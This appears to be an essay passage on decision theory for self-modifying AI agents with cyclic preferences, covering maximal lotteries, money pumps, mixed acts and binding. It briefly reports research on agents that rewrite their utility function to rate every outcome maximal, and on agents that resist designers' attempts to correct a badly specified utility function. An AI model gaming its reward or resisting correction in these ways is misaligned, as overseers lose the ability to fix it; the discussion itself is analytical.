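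An agent that considers modifications one at a time, comparing each proposal with its present self, therefore never randomizes. If it starts as c, it accepts b in place of c, then a in place of b, then c in place of a. Each choice is the maximal lottery for the menu it faced, but the agent still cycles. To avoid this, it has to wait until it has collected all three proposals before choosing.

Perhaps the agent could instead decide as it goes and still end up with the right probabilities. Ghasemi and colleagues study elections in which candidates arrive one by one. The voters must either keep the current winner or switch to the newcomer, and they can't go back to anyone they have rejected. If the rule is regular, they can reproduce its probabilities exactly by switching with a probability equal to the proportional drop in the current winner's probability when the newcomer is added.

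Drawing a criterion at random, in proportion to its weight, is a regular rule, so the agent could use this method. In the running example, with only a and b available, a has a probability of 9/12 because it ranks first on speed (4/12) and fidelity (5/12). When c becomes available, it ranks first on fidelity, and the probability of a falls to 4/12. An agent holding a should switch to c with probability 5/9, and one holding b should stay with b. This gives final probabilities of 4/12 for a, 3/12 for b and 5/12 for c, as the rule requires.

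An agent can't follow a maximal lottery by comparing designs one at a time and keeping only the winner. After comparing a and b, it holds a for certain and has lost b, but the maximal lottery over all three designs gives b a 1/3 chance. A software agent can easily avoid this if it can save the designs it rejects. But it must still put off becoming any of them, and it has no rule for how long to wait, since one more discovery could change the probabilities again.

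### The money pump

An agent that pays for each step around the cycle is a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a dean who holds three job contracts and charges a professor $20 for every swap. Gustafsson, who defends transitivity, doesn't find this version convincing, because an agent that knew all the offers in advance could stop in time. Suppose the agent has a and will be offered c in exchange for a, then b for c, then a for b at a small fee. It can foresee that if it took b, it would then pay the fee to get a back. It prefers c to a minus the fee, so it takes c and turns down b.

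A better pump collects the fee first. The agent has a and knows that it will get up to three offers, ending as soon as it accepts one:

1. It keeps a and pays a small fee.
2. It swaps a for b.
3. It swaps a for c.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would accept, since it prefers c to a. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with c, so it would accept that offer too, since it prefers b to c. Refusing the first would then leave it with b, and it would rather pay the fee and have a than have b. So it pays the fee, although it could have kept a without paying by refusing all three offers.

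Five premises lead from this story to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational:

- Some fee is small enough that the agent still prefers a with the fee paid to b.
- At each stage, the agent chooses only by what it can still get.
- The agent expects to choose rationally later on.
- Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational.
- If certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

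The third premise is less demanding than it may look. Some pumps require the agent to trust its future rationality even after it has made an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this by using decision problems in which every recommended choice ends the sequence, as accepting any of the three offers does here. The fourth premise is more open to dispute. *Money Pump with Foresight*, which describes a pump that works because the exploiter is persistent, questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

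Gustafsson had also proposed, in 2013, an argument that involves no trades. An agent with cyclic preferences chooses once among a, b and c, and whichever it picks, it prefers another. Levy replied in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) that this argument assumes the agent's pairwise preferences must govern its choice among three options. Levy borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice would feel cowardly staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, but choosing Rome feels cultured. Faced with all three, he can happily go to Rome. Levy adds that an agent could settle the choice at random.

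The drawback of this reply is that an agent that escapes by choosing a definite option has to violate contraction, since Levy observes that the argument without trades needs only contraction. Maurice violates it if he chooses Rome from the three options but home when only Rome and home remain. If the agent can also choose lotteries, it can satisfy contraction and still have an acceptable choice, and its preferences determine which probabilities to use.

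### The reply from convex menus

Brandl and Brandt make a similar reply to the money pump itself. The exploiter offers only a few definite options at a time, never a, b, c and all their mixtures together, so the agent never faces a convex menu. If it did, it could choose its maximal lottery and would have no reason to exchange it for anything else on that menu. They also quote Fishburn's complaint that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an agent with intransitive preferences. That complaint does little to defend the agent in the running example, because all three of its criteria favor having more resources.

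The reply itself assumes that a maximal lottery exists, which continuity and convexity guarantee, and that all the mixtures are available at the start. Whoever makes the offers controls which mixtures are available, unless the agent can create them itself. In the pump that collects its fee first, an agent with a source of randomness could try to create the mixture by drawing a, b or c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 before the first offer, and then accepting only the offer that gives it the successor it drew. But if it drew a, it would have to refuse c at the last stage even though it prefers c, and according to the second premise of the money-pump argument, it wouldn't refuse.

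Later offers must also come from the original menu. The maximal lottery ties with a, so a small bonus is enough to make the agent prefer a. If a payment of m raises the strength of preference for whatever comes with it by m, an agent that doesn't look ahead would exchange the lottery for a plus 0.01. It would then pay 0.6 to replace a with c, because it prefers c with strength 2/3. Finally, it would exchange c for the original lottery plus 0.01, which would leave it 0.58 poorer than when it started. Brandl and Brandt could answer that the bonuses and fees belong on the menu too, and that the agent would have been safe if offered everything at once. That is true, but the agent can't make others present their offers that way.

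A defender of transitivity can accept that cyclic agents do well on convex menus and still call their preferences irrational. Gustafsson's fifth premise needs only one possible situation in which the preferences lead to paying for nothing, and a sequence of separate offers is possible. The premise rests on the idea that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on which offers it happens to receive. Someone who rejects it can say that preferences need only work in the situations an agent will actually face. This is a weak defense for an agent that rewrites itself, since it may well discover possible modifications one by one, even with no exploiter involved. The convex-menu reply shows that a cyclic agent can have a stable choice, but not that the agent will be in a position to make it.

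The last premise is that the lottery stays unresolved. Gustafsson describes another pump, aimed at agents that avoid any path leading to a result they would have rejected at the outset. The agent starts with an equal chance of a, b and c, which is the maximal lottery when the three preferences are equally strong. It can first pay a fee to keep the lottery. If it refuses, the draw takes place, and it can then pay twice the fee to swap a for c, b for a, or c for b, depending on what it drew. It would accept any of these swaps if the doubled fee were small enough. Refusing the first offer would therefore give it an equal chance of the three successors at twice the fee, and it prefers the same chances at the single fee. So it pays to keep a lottery it already had, because it knows it would pay more to swap once the draw gave it a definite successor.

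## What the agent prefers after the draw

Only a definite successor can run, so the agent eventually has to draw from its maximal lottery. Suppose it has just done so. It knows the result but hasn't yet rewritten itself, and it still has the preferences with which it chose the lottery. (Whether the new successor would share them is a separate question.) In the running example, it now prefers something else whatever the result:

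| Result | Probability | What the agent prefers to it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/6 | c | 2/3 |
| b | 1/3 | a | 1 |
| c | 1/2 | b | 1/3 |

### Every result loses to something

The same thing happens whenever the maximal lottery is unique and gives several options positive probability. Every option on the menu then loses to some other option. If some option x lost to nothing, it would be a weak Condorcet winner, so choosing x for certain would be a maximal lottery. This is impossible because the only maximal lottery divides its probability among several options.

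The agent therefore needs a lottery exactly when it will prefer some other option to whichever one it draws. When there are several maximal lotteries, there may be an option that no other option beats, such as a in the earlier case where a and c tie. An agent that used the lottery (1/4, 0, 3/4) and drew c would prefer b, and could have avoided this by choosing a.

If the maximal lottery is unique, then whatever it draws, the agent prefers some other option in its support (the options it could have drawn). Suppose a drawn option x lost to nothing in the support. Since x ties with the lottery, its wins and losses against the support average out to zero, so with no losses it must tie with every option there. The agent could then move a little probability to x, and the new lottery would still tie with every option in the support. It would also still beat every option outside the support, because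 a unique maximal lottery strictly beats those options (a standard theorem of linear programming) and a small enough shift can't reverse that. The new lottery would therefore also be maximal, which contradicts uniqueness.

The agent may also prefer an option that the lottery excluded to the one it drew. Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and C by 80 votes each but beats B by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each, C 2/3, and D zero. Brandl and Brandt intend the delegates to blend the proposals in these proportions rather than draw one. But if these were possible successors and the agent drew B, it would prefer both A and D to B, even though it had been right to exclude D.

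A maximal lottery is therefore a poor way to avoid objections after the draw. For three choices in the running example, the table shows the strength of the agent's strongest objection before the draw and the average strength of its strongest objection afterward.

| Choice | Objection before the draw | Average objection after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| c for certain | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Equal chance of a, b and c | 1/9 | 2/3 |
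| Maximal lottery | 0 | 11/18 |

An agent that cared only about the last column would choose c. Such an agent would never need to randomize, in this example or any other, because an average of several figures can't be lower than the lowest of them. The maximal lottery removes every objection before the draw, but in this example the objection after the draw is on average almost twice as strong as the one to c.

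### Why a tie with the lottery doesn't help

A maximal lottery ties with everything in its support, so the agent is still indifferent between its result and the lottery after the draw. If it has drawn b, it does not strictly prefer to draw again, and it would refuse if drawing again cost anything. But it would pay to exchange b for a.

Transitive preferences would rule out this combination. An agent that preferred a to b, and was indifferent between b and the lottery, would have to prefer a to the lottery. Since it prefers nothing to the lottery, it would prefer nothing to b either. A game player who maximizes expected utility can therefore roll dice to choose a move and then make it without regret, because each move that could come up is as good as any other against what the player expects the opponent to do.

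What the cyclic agent does after drawing b depends on its menu:

| Menu after drawing b | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Keep b, or draw again | Either |
| Keep b, or swap it for c | b |
| Keep b, or swap it for a | a |
| Anything that was available before the draw | Draw again |

The last row is the natural case for a software agent that still has all its designs. The maximal lottery is the only unbeaten option on that menu, so an agent that always chose an unbeaten option would keep redrawing and never adopt a successor.

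The agent could instead plan to swap whatever it draws for the successor it prefers to that one. The lottery (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) would then become (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), since a becomes c, b becomes a, and c becomes b. The plan improves on every possible result, yet before the draw the agent is indifferent between the new lottery and the original. The agent would also prefer a for certain to the new lottery, with strength 7/18, though it did not prefer a for certain to the original.

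Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe different ways to handle a conflict between one's preferences before and after learning something. A *myopic* agent does what looks best at each moment, so it would swap b for a. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. If it knew that it would get exactly one offer after the draw to swap the result for a successor it preferred, it could instead draw a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. After the swap, the probabilities would be 1/6 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/2 for c, as the maximal lottery requires. But this plan depends on knowing how many swaps there will be, which an agent that can keep rewriting itself may not know.

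A *resolute* agent carries out its original plan, so it would keep b. But it needs a reason to keep b when it prefers a and can still get it.

### Honoring a fair draw

People often accept the result of a coin toss because the toss was fair. In an example from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), a mother has one treat and two children whom she likes equally. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which ranks the toss no higher than giving the good to one person outright.

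If tossing the coin was better than handing over the treat, why shouldn't the mother toss again after the first child wins? Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would spoil the equal chances. The second child would have had a 1/2 chance of winning the first toss and a 1/4 chance of losing it but winning the second, or 3/4 in all. Another answer, which they consider compatible with theirs, is that the first child owns the treat once the coin has landed.

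The agent wants to replace its result with a particular rival, but it doesn't strictly prefer to draw again. The mother is in almost the reverse position, since she may want to toss again but doesn't want to move the treat from one child to the other.

The mother also strictly prefers the toss to either sure result, so she has something to lose by ignoring the coin. The agent doesn't prefer its lottery to any successor the lottery may produce. No agent that uses the sample-and-compare rule could have the mother's preferences. If it preferred a lottery to every option in the support, averaging over those options would mean that it preferred the lottery to itself, which is impossible. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) defines *strict maximality* as strictly preferring every maximal lottery to every lottery that is not maximal.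 Agents that maximize expected utility satisfy this condition, but an agent with a three-way cycle does not, because option a is not maximal and still ties with the maximal lottery.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) distinguishes between valuing an uncertain prospect in its own right and valuing it only for its possible outcomes. The mother values the toss in its own right, but the cyclic agent judges lotteries only by comparing their outcomes. Once it knows the outcome, the lottery therefore gives it no further reason to keep b.

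Perhaps the mother can follow the result of the toss only because she has no favorite. Bradley and Stefánsson have a harder case, in which someone can either give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to whoever wins. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person would produce slightly more benefit in total. They argue that the decision maker should still give it to the winner, because having a chance was already a benefit to both people in the toss, and ignoring the result would destroy that benefit. If they are right, someone can have good reason to follow the result of a draw even while preferring a particular alternative.

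This argument is somewhat persuasive for an agent made up of sub-agents, because each sub-agent might value having had a chance. But a maximal lottery isn't designed to share chances fairly. In the running example, speed has more weight than reliability (4/12 against 3/12), but its favorite, a, has a lower probability than reliability's favorite (2/12 against 4/12). Drawing a criterion in proportion to its weight would be a more obvious way to be fair. And if the agent valued fairness enough to prefer a draw to each of its possible results, its preferences would violate convexity, so it could no longer use the argument from convexity to justify the maximal lottery's probabilities.

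### Counting risks that are already past

*Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) explains Machina's own reply to the puzzle, which doesn't depend on fairness. In that account, a person's later preferences should take account of the risks they have already borne. To decide whether to depart from a plan, they ask whether it would have been better to include the departure from the start.

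This rule would let the cyclic agent keep b. Swapping b for a would be equivalent to having chosen the lottery (1/2, 0, 1/2) at the start, with all of b's probability moved to a. The agent is indifferent between that lottery and the maximal one, so it has no strict reason to swap. It never has a strict reason to depart from a maximal lottery, because the altered plan is itself a lottery, and the agent doesn't prefer any other lottery to a maximal one.

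The wish for a disappears because the sample-and-compare rule draws from the two plans independently. It therefore compares the added chance of a with a fresh draw from the maximal lottery, with which a ties, rather than with the b that a would replace. That makes sense while the agent doesn't know the result. Once it knows it has b, the comparison still includes successors that it might have drawn but didn't.

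Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, quote Machina's defense of such comparisons. Machina objects that the usual charge of inconsistency assumes *consequentialism*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Machina considers this principle a version of the separability that these agents reject. The cyclic agent rejects independence, so it can make the same defense. But φ was built partly from the agent's preference for a over b. Under Machina's rule, the agent would act on that preference if a and b were its only options from the start, but ignore it if they were the two options remaining after a draw. An agent could consistently do this, but it would need a reason to think that the draw matters, and its preferences between successors don't provide one.

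Dekel and colleagues also describe Edi Karni and Zvi Safra's approach, in which preferences stay the same before and after the draw. Karni and Safra suggest that players should consider only plans they would carry out. A plan to randomize passes this test if the agent prefers no alternative to any result the draw may produce. This can work for their players, who have transitive preferences. An agent with no unbeaten option is left with no plan, because every definite choice and every lottery fails the test.

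### Mixed acts in Death in Damascus

Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by its expected effects, face a related problem called *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. Death has predicted whether a traveler will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and waits in the predicted city. Choosing either city is evidence that Death is there, so as soon as the traveler leans toward one, the other looks better. Khan (2023) calls this decision instability in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*.

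Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats the problem as a zero-sum game against Death. Tossing a fair coin to choose the city is a *mixed act*, a choice of probabilities for definite acts. If dying is worth −100 and surviving 0, the toss guarantees an expected utility of −50, whatever Death does. Harper calls an act *ratifiable* if, assuming one has chosen it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. The coin toss is ratifiable, but neither city is.

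The solution resembles a maximal lottery, since no definite choice is stable but a random one is. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) raises the worry that a mixed act only postpones regret. A traveler whom the coin sends to Aleppo will expect Death to have foreseen this, and will wish to be in Damascus.

Whether the traveler regrets the coin's result depends on what Death can predict. Harper assumes that Death can foresee that the traveler will use a coin, but not how it will land. If so, when the coin sends the traveler to Aleppo, he still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and has no reason to change course. If Death can foresee the result, the traveler will regret it, but Plommer argues that in that case the mixed act was never stable.

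Plommer illustrates the point with a game show. The host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicts the contestant won't take, and box A always contains an extra $10. Suppose the contestant decides to take A with probability 11/20. If the host foresees the final choice, the contestant is sure to miss the $100, so the mixed act is worth $5.50 on average. But after deciding on it, the contestant thinks the $100 is in B with probability 11/20, which makes either box worth $55 if taken outright. Schwarz likewise finds it implausible to recommend stable indecision when someone can predict how the indecision will be resolved.

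| Situation | Before the draw | After the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler, if Death can't foresee how the coin lands | Prefers nothing to the coin toss | Is indifferent between the cities |
| Contestant, if the host foresees the final choice | Prefers either box to the mixed act | Prefers the other box |
| Agent with cyclic preferences | Prefers nothing to the maximal lottery | Prefers a particular rival |

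Only the cyclic agent is content before the draw and discontented after it. The traveler always prefers surviving to dying, but the choice is unstable because each act is evidence about where Death is. An unpredictable coin removes that evidence. The cyclic agent already knows everything relevant about a and b, and it prefers a no matter how it came to have b, so a better source of randomness wouldn't help.

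The coin also benefits the traveler. The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the traveler can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin decide. This cuts the chance of death from almost 1 to 1/2, which is worth a small fee. The cyclic agent wouldn't pay any fee to exchange b for the maximal lottery, because it is indifferent between them.

### Binding oneself to the result

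If no argument can persuade the agent to keep b, the agent could give up the choice before the draw. For example, it could write a program that draws a design, installs it and deletes the others in a single step. The agent would then never know the result while it could still act on its old preferences.

Binding has a definite value when swaps would cost money. Suppose the agent, if free to swap once, would pay a fee of 0.1 to exchange its result for the successor it preferred. It would end up with the lottery (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and 0.1 less money. That lottery ties with the maximal one, so binding is worth exactly the fee it saves. If someone could charge the most the agent was willing to pay after each result, binding would save 11/18 on average. If the single swap cost nothing, the agent would be indifferent between binding itself and remaining free to swap.

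Binding also prevents endless reconsideration. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines the doomed traveler halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. After a few steps toward either city, the traveler thinks Death is more likely to be there and turns around. This continues for four hours, until there is just enough time to reach the nearer city. An agent with cyclic preferences and a deadline could spend its time the same way, replacing b with a, a with c, and c with b. What it became would then depend on when time ran out, not on the probabilities in its maximal lottery.

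These are good reasons to want the ability to bind oneself, but Meacham denies that they justify the decision rule that made binding necessary. He is arguing against a principle that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne proposed in 2004, which says that if a decision theory causes trouble only for agents who can't bind themselves, the trouble doesn't count against the theory. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does with the rest, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses far more than the whole apple is worth. If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to taking a finite number of pieces and do very well.

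Meacham replies that this describes a different decision problem, with more options. Eve would do well if she could bind herself, but that doesn't excuse advice that ruins her when she can't. Meacham makes the same complaint about mixed acts, which require a suitable chance device and the willpower to obey it. A maximal lottery gives the agent only the probabilities. If the agent can't commit to the result, the fact that a bound agent wouldn't object beforehand doesn't settle what the unbound agent should do with b.

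An agent that can commit itself to the result of a draw can also commit itself to c, and its later objection to c would have a strength of only 1/3. The ability to commit therefore doesn't explain why the agent should use the maximal lottery, and its reason for doing so must come entirely from its preferences before the draw. Commitment also doesn't remove the later objection. If b comes up, the agent's old preferences still favor a, and the commitment only prevents it from acting on them.

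Meacham also describes *committal decision theory*, under which an agent does whatever it would originally have wanted to bind itself to do, even if it has no special power to bind itself. Meacham states the rule for agents that maximize expected utility, but one can adapt it to a cyclic agent by having the agent use a maximal lottery to choose among complete plans. Having drawn b, the agent would keep it, because the only plan to which it preferred no other included keeping the result.

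This would make the draw final without any lock, but it requires the agent to reject a even though the agent prefers a, can have it, and has learned nothing that counts against it. Meacham acknowledges that rules of this kind have awkward results elsewhere. Under such a rule, for example, an alcoholic should go to a bar and not drink, even if she expects to start drinking once there. Similarly, a cyclic agent that adopted the rule without being sure of following it later might draw b, abandon the plan, and begin paying for swaps.

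## Whether the successor that is drawn would stay in place

The objections that follow a draw are the old agent's. Once the rewrite is complete, the successor is running instead, and it may have different preferences about what to become next. If it can rewrite itself too, it will stay in place only as long as it prefers to.

No published work appears to apply maximal lotteries to an agent's own self-modification, so whether the successor would stay in place has to be inferred from results about other problems. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes them for aligning language models, and *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* treats them as electoral systems. The most similar proposal is the random self-modification in *Why Not Subagents?*, which fills gaps in an agent's preferences. In its example, two people share a pizza and either can veto a change of topping.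 Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy below both and the other ranks it above both, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, each agrees to give up one veto with a certain probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. The cyclic agent can't gain in this way, because its maximal lottery only ties with each successor it may produce.

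### Present and future utility functions

Suppose an agent that is rewarded for winning at chess finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score. The change is ideal according to the new function but a mistake according to the old one, since the modified agent would have no reason to win. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* uses this example to distinguish agents by which utility function they use to judge the future, and by whether they realize that their modified self will choose the later actions.

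| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either self | Makes itself satisfied with anything |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | Is indifferent to modification, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its modified self | Makes only harmless changes |

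Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act equally well by the original utility function. The agent may still make changes that do no harm by that standard, such as speeding up its code. The proof works one step at a time. Each action includes a choice of the next policy, so an action that picks a worse policy is worse than one that keeps the present policy, and an optimal agent wouldn't take it.

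This argument works only if the agent has an optimal choice at every step, and an agent whose preferences form a three-way cycle has no optimal choice among its definite successors. The theorem can therefore explain why a coherent successor would stay as it is, but it doesn't apply to the cyclic agent that chooses the successor.

### A successor with settled preferences

Suppose the draw selects b, and b is a coherent, realistic agent whose utility function favors what b would bring about over what a or c would. Then b will refuse to become a, however strongly the old agent preferred a. But a and c would also have stayed in place if they had been built that way, and so would a badly designed fourth candidate, so b's staying is no evidence that the draw was right. The successor's approval is not evidence either, since the chess agent that gave every outcome the top score would approve of anything.

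It can even be bad for the successor to stay in place. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

A successor with coherent preferences won't necessarily stay in place. If the lottery selects program b, and b's utility function ranks program a first, the new agent will turn itself into a while keeping its goals.

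A successor may also come to favor itself through a criterion it inherits. The agent in the running example judges successors partly by fidelity to its present goals. Suppose each successor keeps the three criteria and their weights, but takes "present goals" to mean its own, so that it ranks itself first on fidelity. In its own judgment, successor a then beats both rivals on speed and fidelity, by 9/12 to 3/12. Successor b, in its own judgment, beats a on reliability and fidelity, by 8/12 to 4/12, and beats c on everything. Successor c already ranked first on fidelity, so the new reading doesn't help it, and it still loses to b on speed and reliability, by 7/12 to 5/12.

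If c acts on that comparison, it becomes b and stays there. A draw with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for a, b and c therefore has a 5/6 chance of ending with b and a 1/6 chance of ending with a. A realistic agent would foresee this and treat c as a slower way of becoming b. Only a and b would last, and the agent prefers a to b, so it should choose a with certainty instead of holding a lottery.

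### A successor that keeps the cycle

Now suppose all three successors inherit the old strengths of preference unchanged, and each replaces itself with the rival it prefers. The probabilities of a, b and c then rotate:

| Number of swaps | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If swaps happen at regular intervals, the agent spends a third of its time as each successor, and the lottery determines only where the rotation starts. If the agent instead waits before each swap for a time inversely proportional to the strength of its preference, it spends 3/11 of its time as a, 2/11 as b and 6/11 as c, which doesn't match the maximal lottery's probabilities either.

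An agent that foresaw the rotation would have little reason to care about the draw. It would be choosing among three starting points for the same endless sequence, and the results would differ only in the first few stages.

### A successor that draws again

A successor could instead inherit both the preferences and the rule for handling them. Each time it reviewed its design, it would compute the maximal lottery and draw from it again. In the running example, a new draw gives the same result as the last one with probability

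(1/6)² + (1/3)² + (1/2)² = 14/36,

so the agent changes with probability 22/36, or about 61%, at each review. On average, it changes after 1.2 reviews if it is a, 1.5 if it is b and 2 if it is c. The chance that it gets through ten reviews in a row without changing is about 1 in 2,000.

The distribution is stable, because after every review an outsider who didn't know the results would assign probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to a, b and c. The agent itself keeps changing without improving. A move from a to b is as likely as a move from b to a, since each requires one draw of a and one of b. The same is true of the other pairs, so half of all changes are to a successor that the agent likes less than the one it gives up.

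Repeated draws can be the intended behavior for a language model that answers many prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe a lottery over several responses as a record of unresolved disagreement. But an agent that redraws its own design may replace itself before it finishes anything.

A small penalty for rewriting doesn't make the agent stay if the agent takes the penalty into account when it computes the lottery. Suppose any change carries a penalty of 0.1, which weakens the preference for the new successor by that amount. If the agent is currently c, the strengths become φ(a,b) = 1, φ(b,c) = 7/30 and φ(c,a) = 23/30. By the three-option formula, the probabilities of a, b and c are 7/60, 23/60 and 1/2. The chance of staying as c is the same as before because it depends on the strength of the preference between a and b, which doesn't change when both carry the same penalty.

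A large enough cost keeps the successor in place. If the cost is above 1/3, c beats both of its rivals, so an agent that has become c will stay. The threshold is 2/3 for a and 1 for b. If the cost is between 1/3 and 2/3, the agent keeps redrawing until it becomes c, so the result is certain and the lottery affects only how long the agent takes to reach it.

### A rule for staying put

The agent can stop redrawing if it draws only when it strictly prefers the menu's maximal lottery p to its current option x, that is, when φ(p,x) > 0. Every option in the support of p ties with p, so an agent that has drawn a, b or c stays. When the maximal lottery is unique, the agent strictly prefers it to every option outside the support, so an agent that starts as one of those options will draw. If the menu is also fixed, the agent draws at most once.

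An agent may draw again when a new design appears. Suppose the new design is d, and the agent prefers a to d and b to d with strength 1, but d to c with strength 2. The maximal lottery now gives probability 6/11 to a, 3/11 to c, 2/11 to d and 0 to b. An agent that had drawn b prefers this lottery to b with strength 3/11, so it draws again, even though it may get c or d, both of which it likes less than b. An agent that had drawn c stays, although it prefers d to c with strength 2.

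Under the rule, the final probabilities also depend on the order in which the agent discovers its options. An agent that drew before discovering *d*, and then followed the rule, ends up as *a* with probability 35%, *c* with 59% and *d* with 6%. If it had known about *d* from the start, the probabilities would have been 55%, 27% and 18%.

Rules that favor staying have precedents. Everitt and colleagues discuss Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley proposes an *inertia assumption*, under which an agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. Bewley's theory allows incomplete preferences, so it covers agents with no preference between the status quo and an alternative. But an agent that has drawn b prefers a, so inertia alone would let it switch.

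To rule out that switch, the agent needs another principle, that it should move only to an option that nothing else on the menu beats. Successor a fails because c beats it. The maximal lottery passes, but the agent doesn't prefer it to b, so it remains b. But b is beaten too. If being beaten is a reason not to move to a, it is hard to see why it isn't also a reason not to remain b, unless the option the agent already has is special in some way.

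One answer is that reopening a decision uses resources and can disrupt other plans. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that planners with limited resources and a need for coordination can rationally have habits of not reconsidering what they have decided. This applies to a self-modifying agent, since its other plans depend on what it will be. It is a good reason not to hold a review every hour, but a weaker reason to keep b once the agent has held a review and found that it could become a. Bratman restricts the defense to guard against "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's term for following a rule even when breaking it would do more good. He emphasizes cases in which the agent doesn't deliberate about whether to reconsider.

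A better argument assumes that the agent has both memory and foresight. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an *unlosing agent*, which follows its preferences but remembers its past decisions and decides differently when inconsistency would make it lose. Suppose such an agent never returns to a successor it has left. If it has drawn b and acts on each preference as it comes, it becomes a, then c, and stops, because the only successor it prefers to c is b. It would rather have kept b. If it looks ahead, it sees that leaving b for a would end with c, so it stays. Leaving a would end with b, and leaving c would end with a, so it keeps whichever successor it drew.

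This argument gives the agent a reason to stay that comes from its own preferences, but it depends on the record of past choices. Suppose the agent had no record and chose based only on which successor it currently was. If a would stay, b would become a. Then c would stay too, because becoming b would lead to a, which the agent likes less than c. But if c would stay, a would become c, which contradicts the assumption that a would stay. The same contradiction arises if we start with b or c, so without randomness or a record, no successor can consistently stay.

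The argument also applies only to a cycle of three. On larger menus, an agent that looks ahead can have reason to switch successors. The agent must also treat any successor it has already left as unavailable, even if it could still install it. *A confusion about preference orderings* notes that money-pump arguments assume an agent's past trades don't influence what it wants now. An agent that rules out successors because it has already left them violates that assumption, at least in how it acts.

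The agent could also rewrite the staying rule. It would prefer to suspend the rule, change from b to a, and then restore the rule, since it would then remain a. If it applies the rule to this proposal too, it stays as b, because it moves only for a maximal lottery that it strictly prefers. But if it judges proposals to change its rules by ordinary pairwise comparison, it will suspend the rule and change to a as soon as it would have without the rule.

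An agent that follows the rule looks from the outside like a coherent agent that ranks b first, because both always refuse a. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar point about agents that pick one of several acceptable plans and then follow it. The agents' later behavior looks like a strict preference, but it doesn't show that the other plans were unacceptable at the start.

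### An agent that needs a cycle or a random policy

Armstrong gives another example, in which self-modification can lead toward cyclic choices. The agent in *Agents that don't become maximisers* cares only that the expected value of some quantity U is between 4 and 6. It has three actions, which set U to 0, 5 and 10. One of them will be removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two.

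A policy without randomness specifies a choice for each of the three possible pairs, so there are eight such policies. Two of them are cyclic. For example, the agent could choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which gives an average of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. The other six policies follow a ranking. Each of them differs from a cyclic policy in one choice, which moves the average by 5/3 or 10/3 and takes it out of the range. Choosing at random between the two remaining actions also keeps the average in the range, because all three values are equally likely and the average is again 5.

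This agent doesn't need to modify itself. It can wait to find out which action is missing, then choose 5 if that is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. Either way, the expected value of U is 5.

If the actions instead set U to 0, 4 and 11, waiting can fail. The cyclic policies and the random one still average 5, but if chance removes 11, no mixture of 0 and 4 averages more than 4. The agent then misses its target whatever it does, so it has no reason to make the choice its overall plan required. It therefore wants to rewrite itself, before it learns which action is missing, to follow a policy that averages 5. Armstrong offers such agents as exceptions to the common view that almost any agent able to modify itself will become an expected-utility maximizer.

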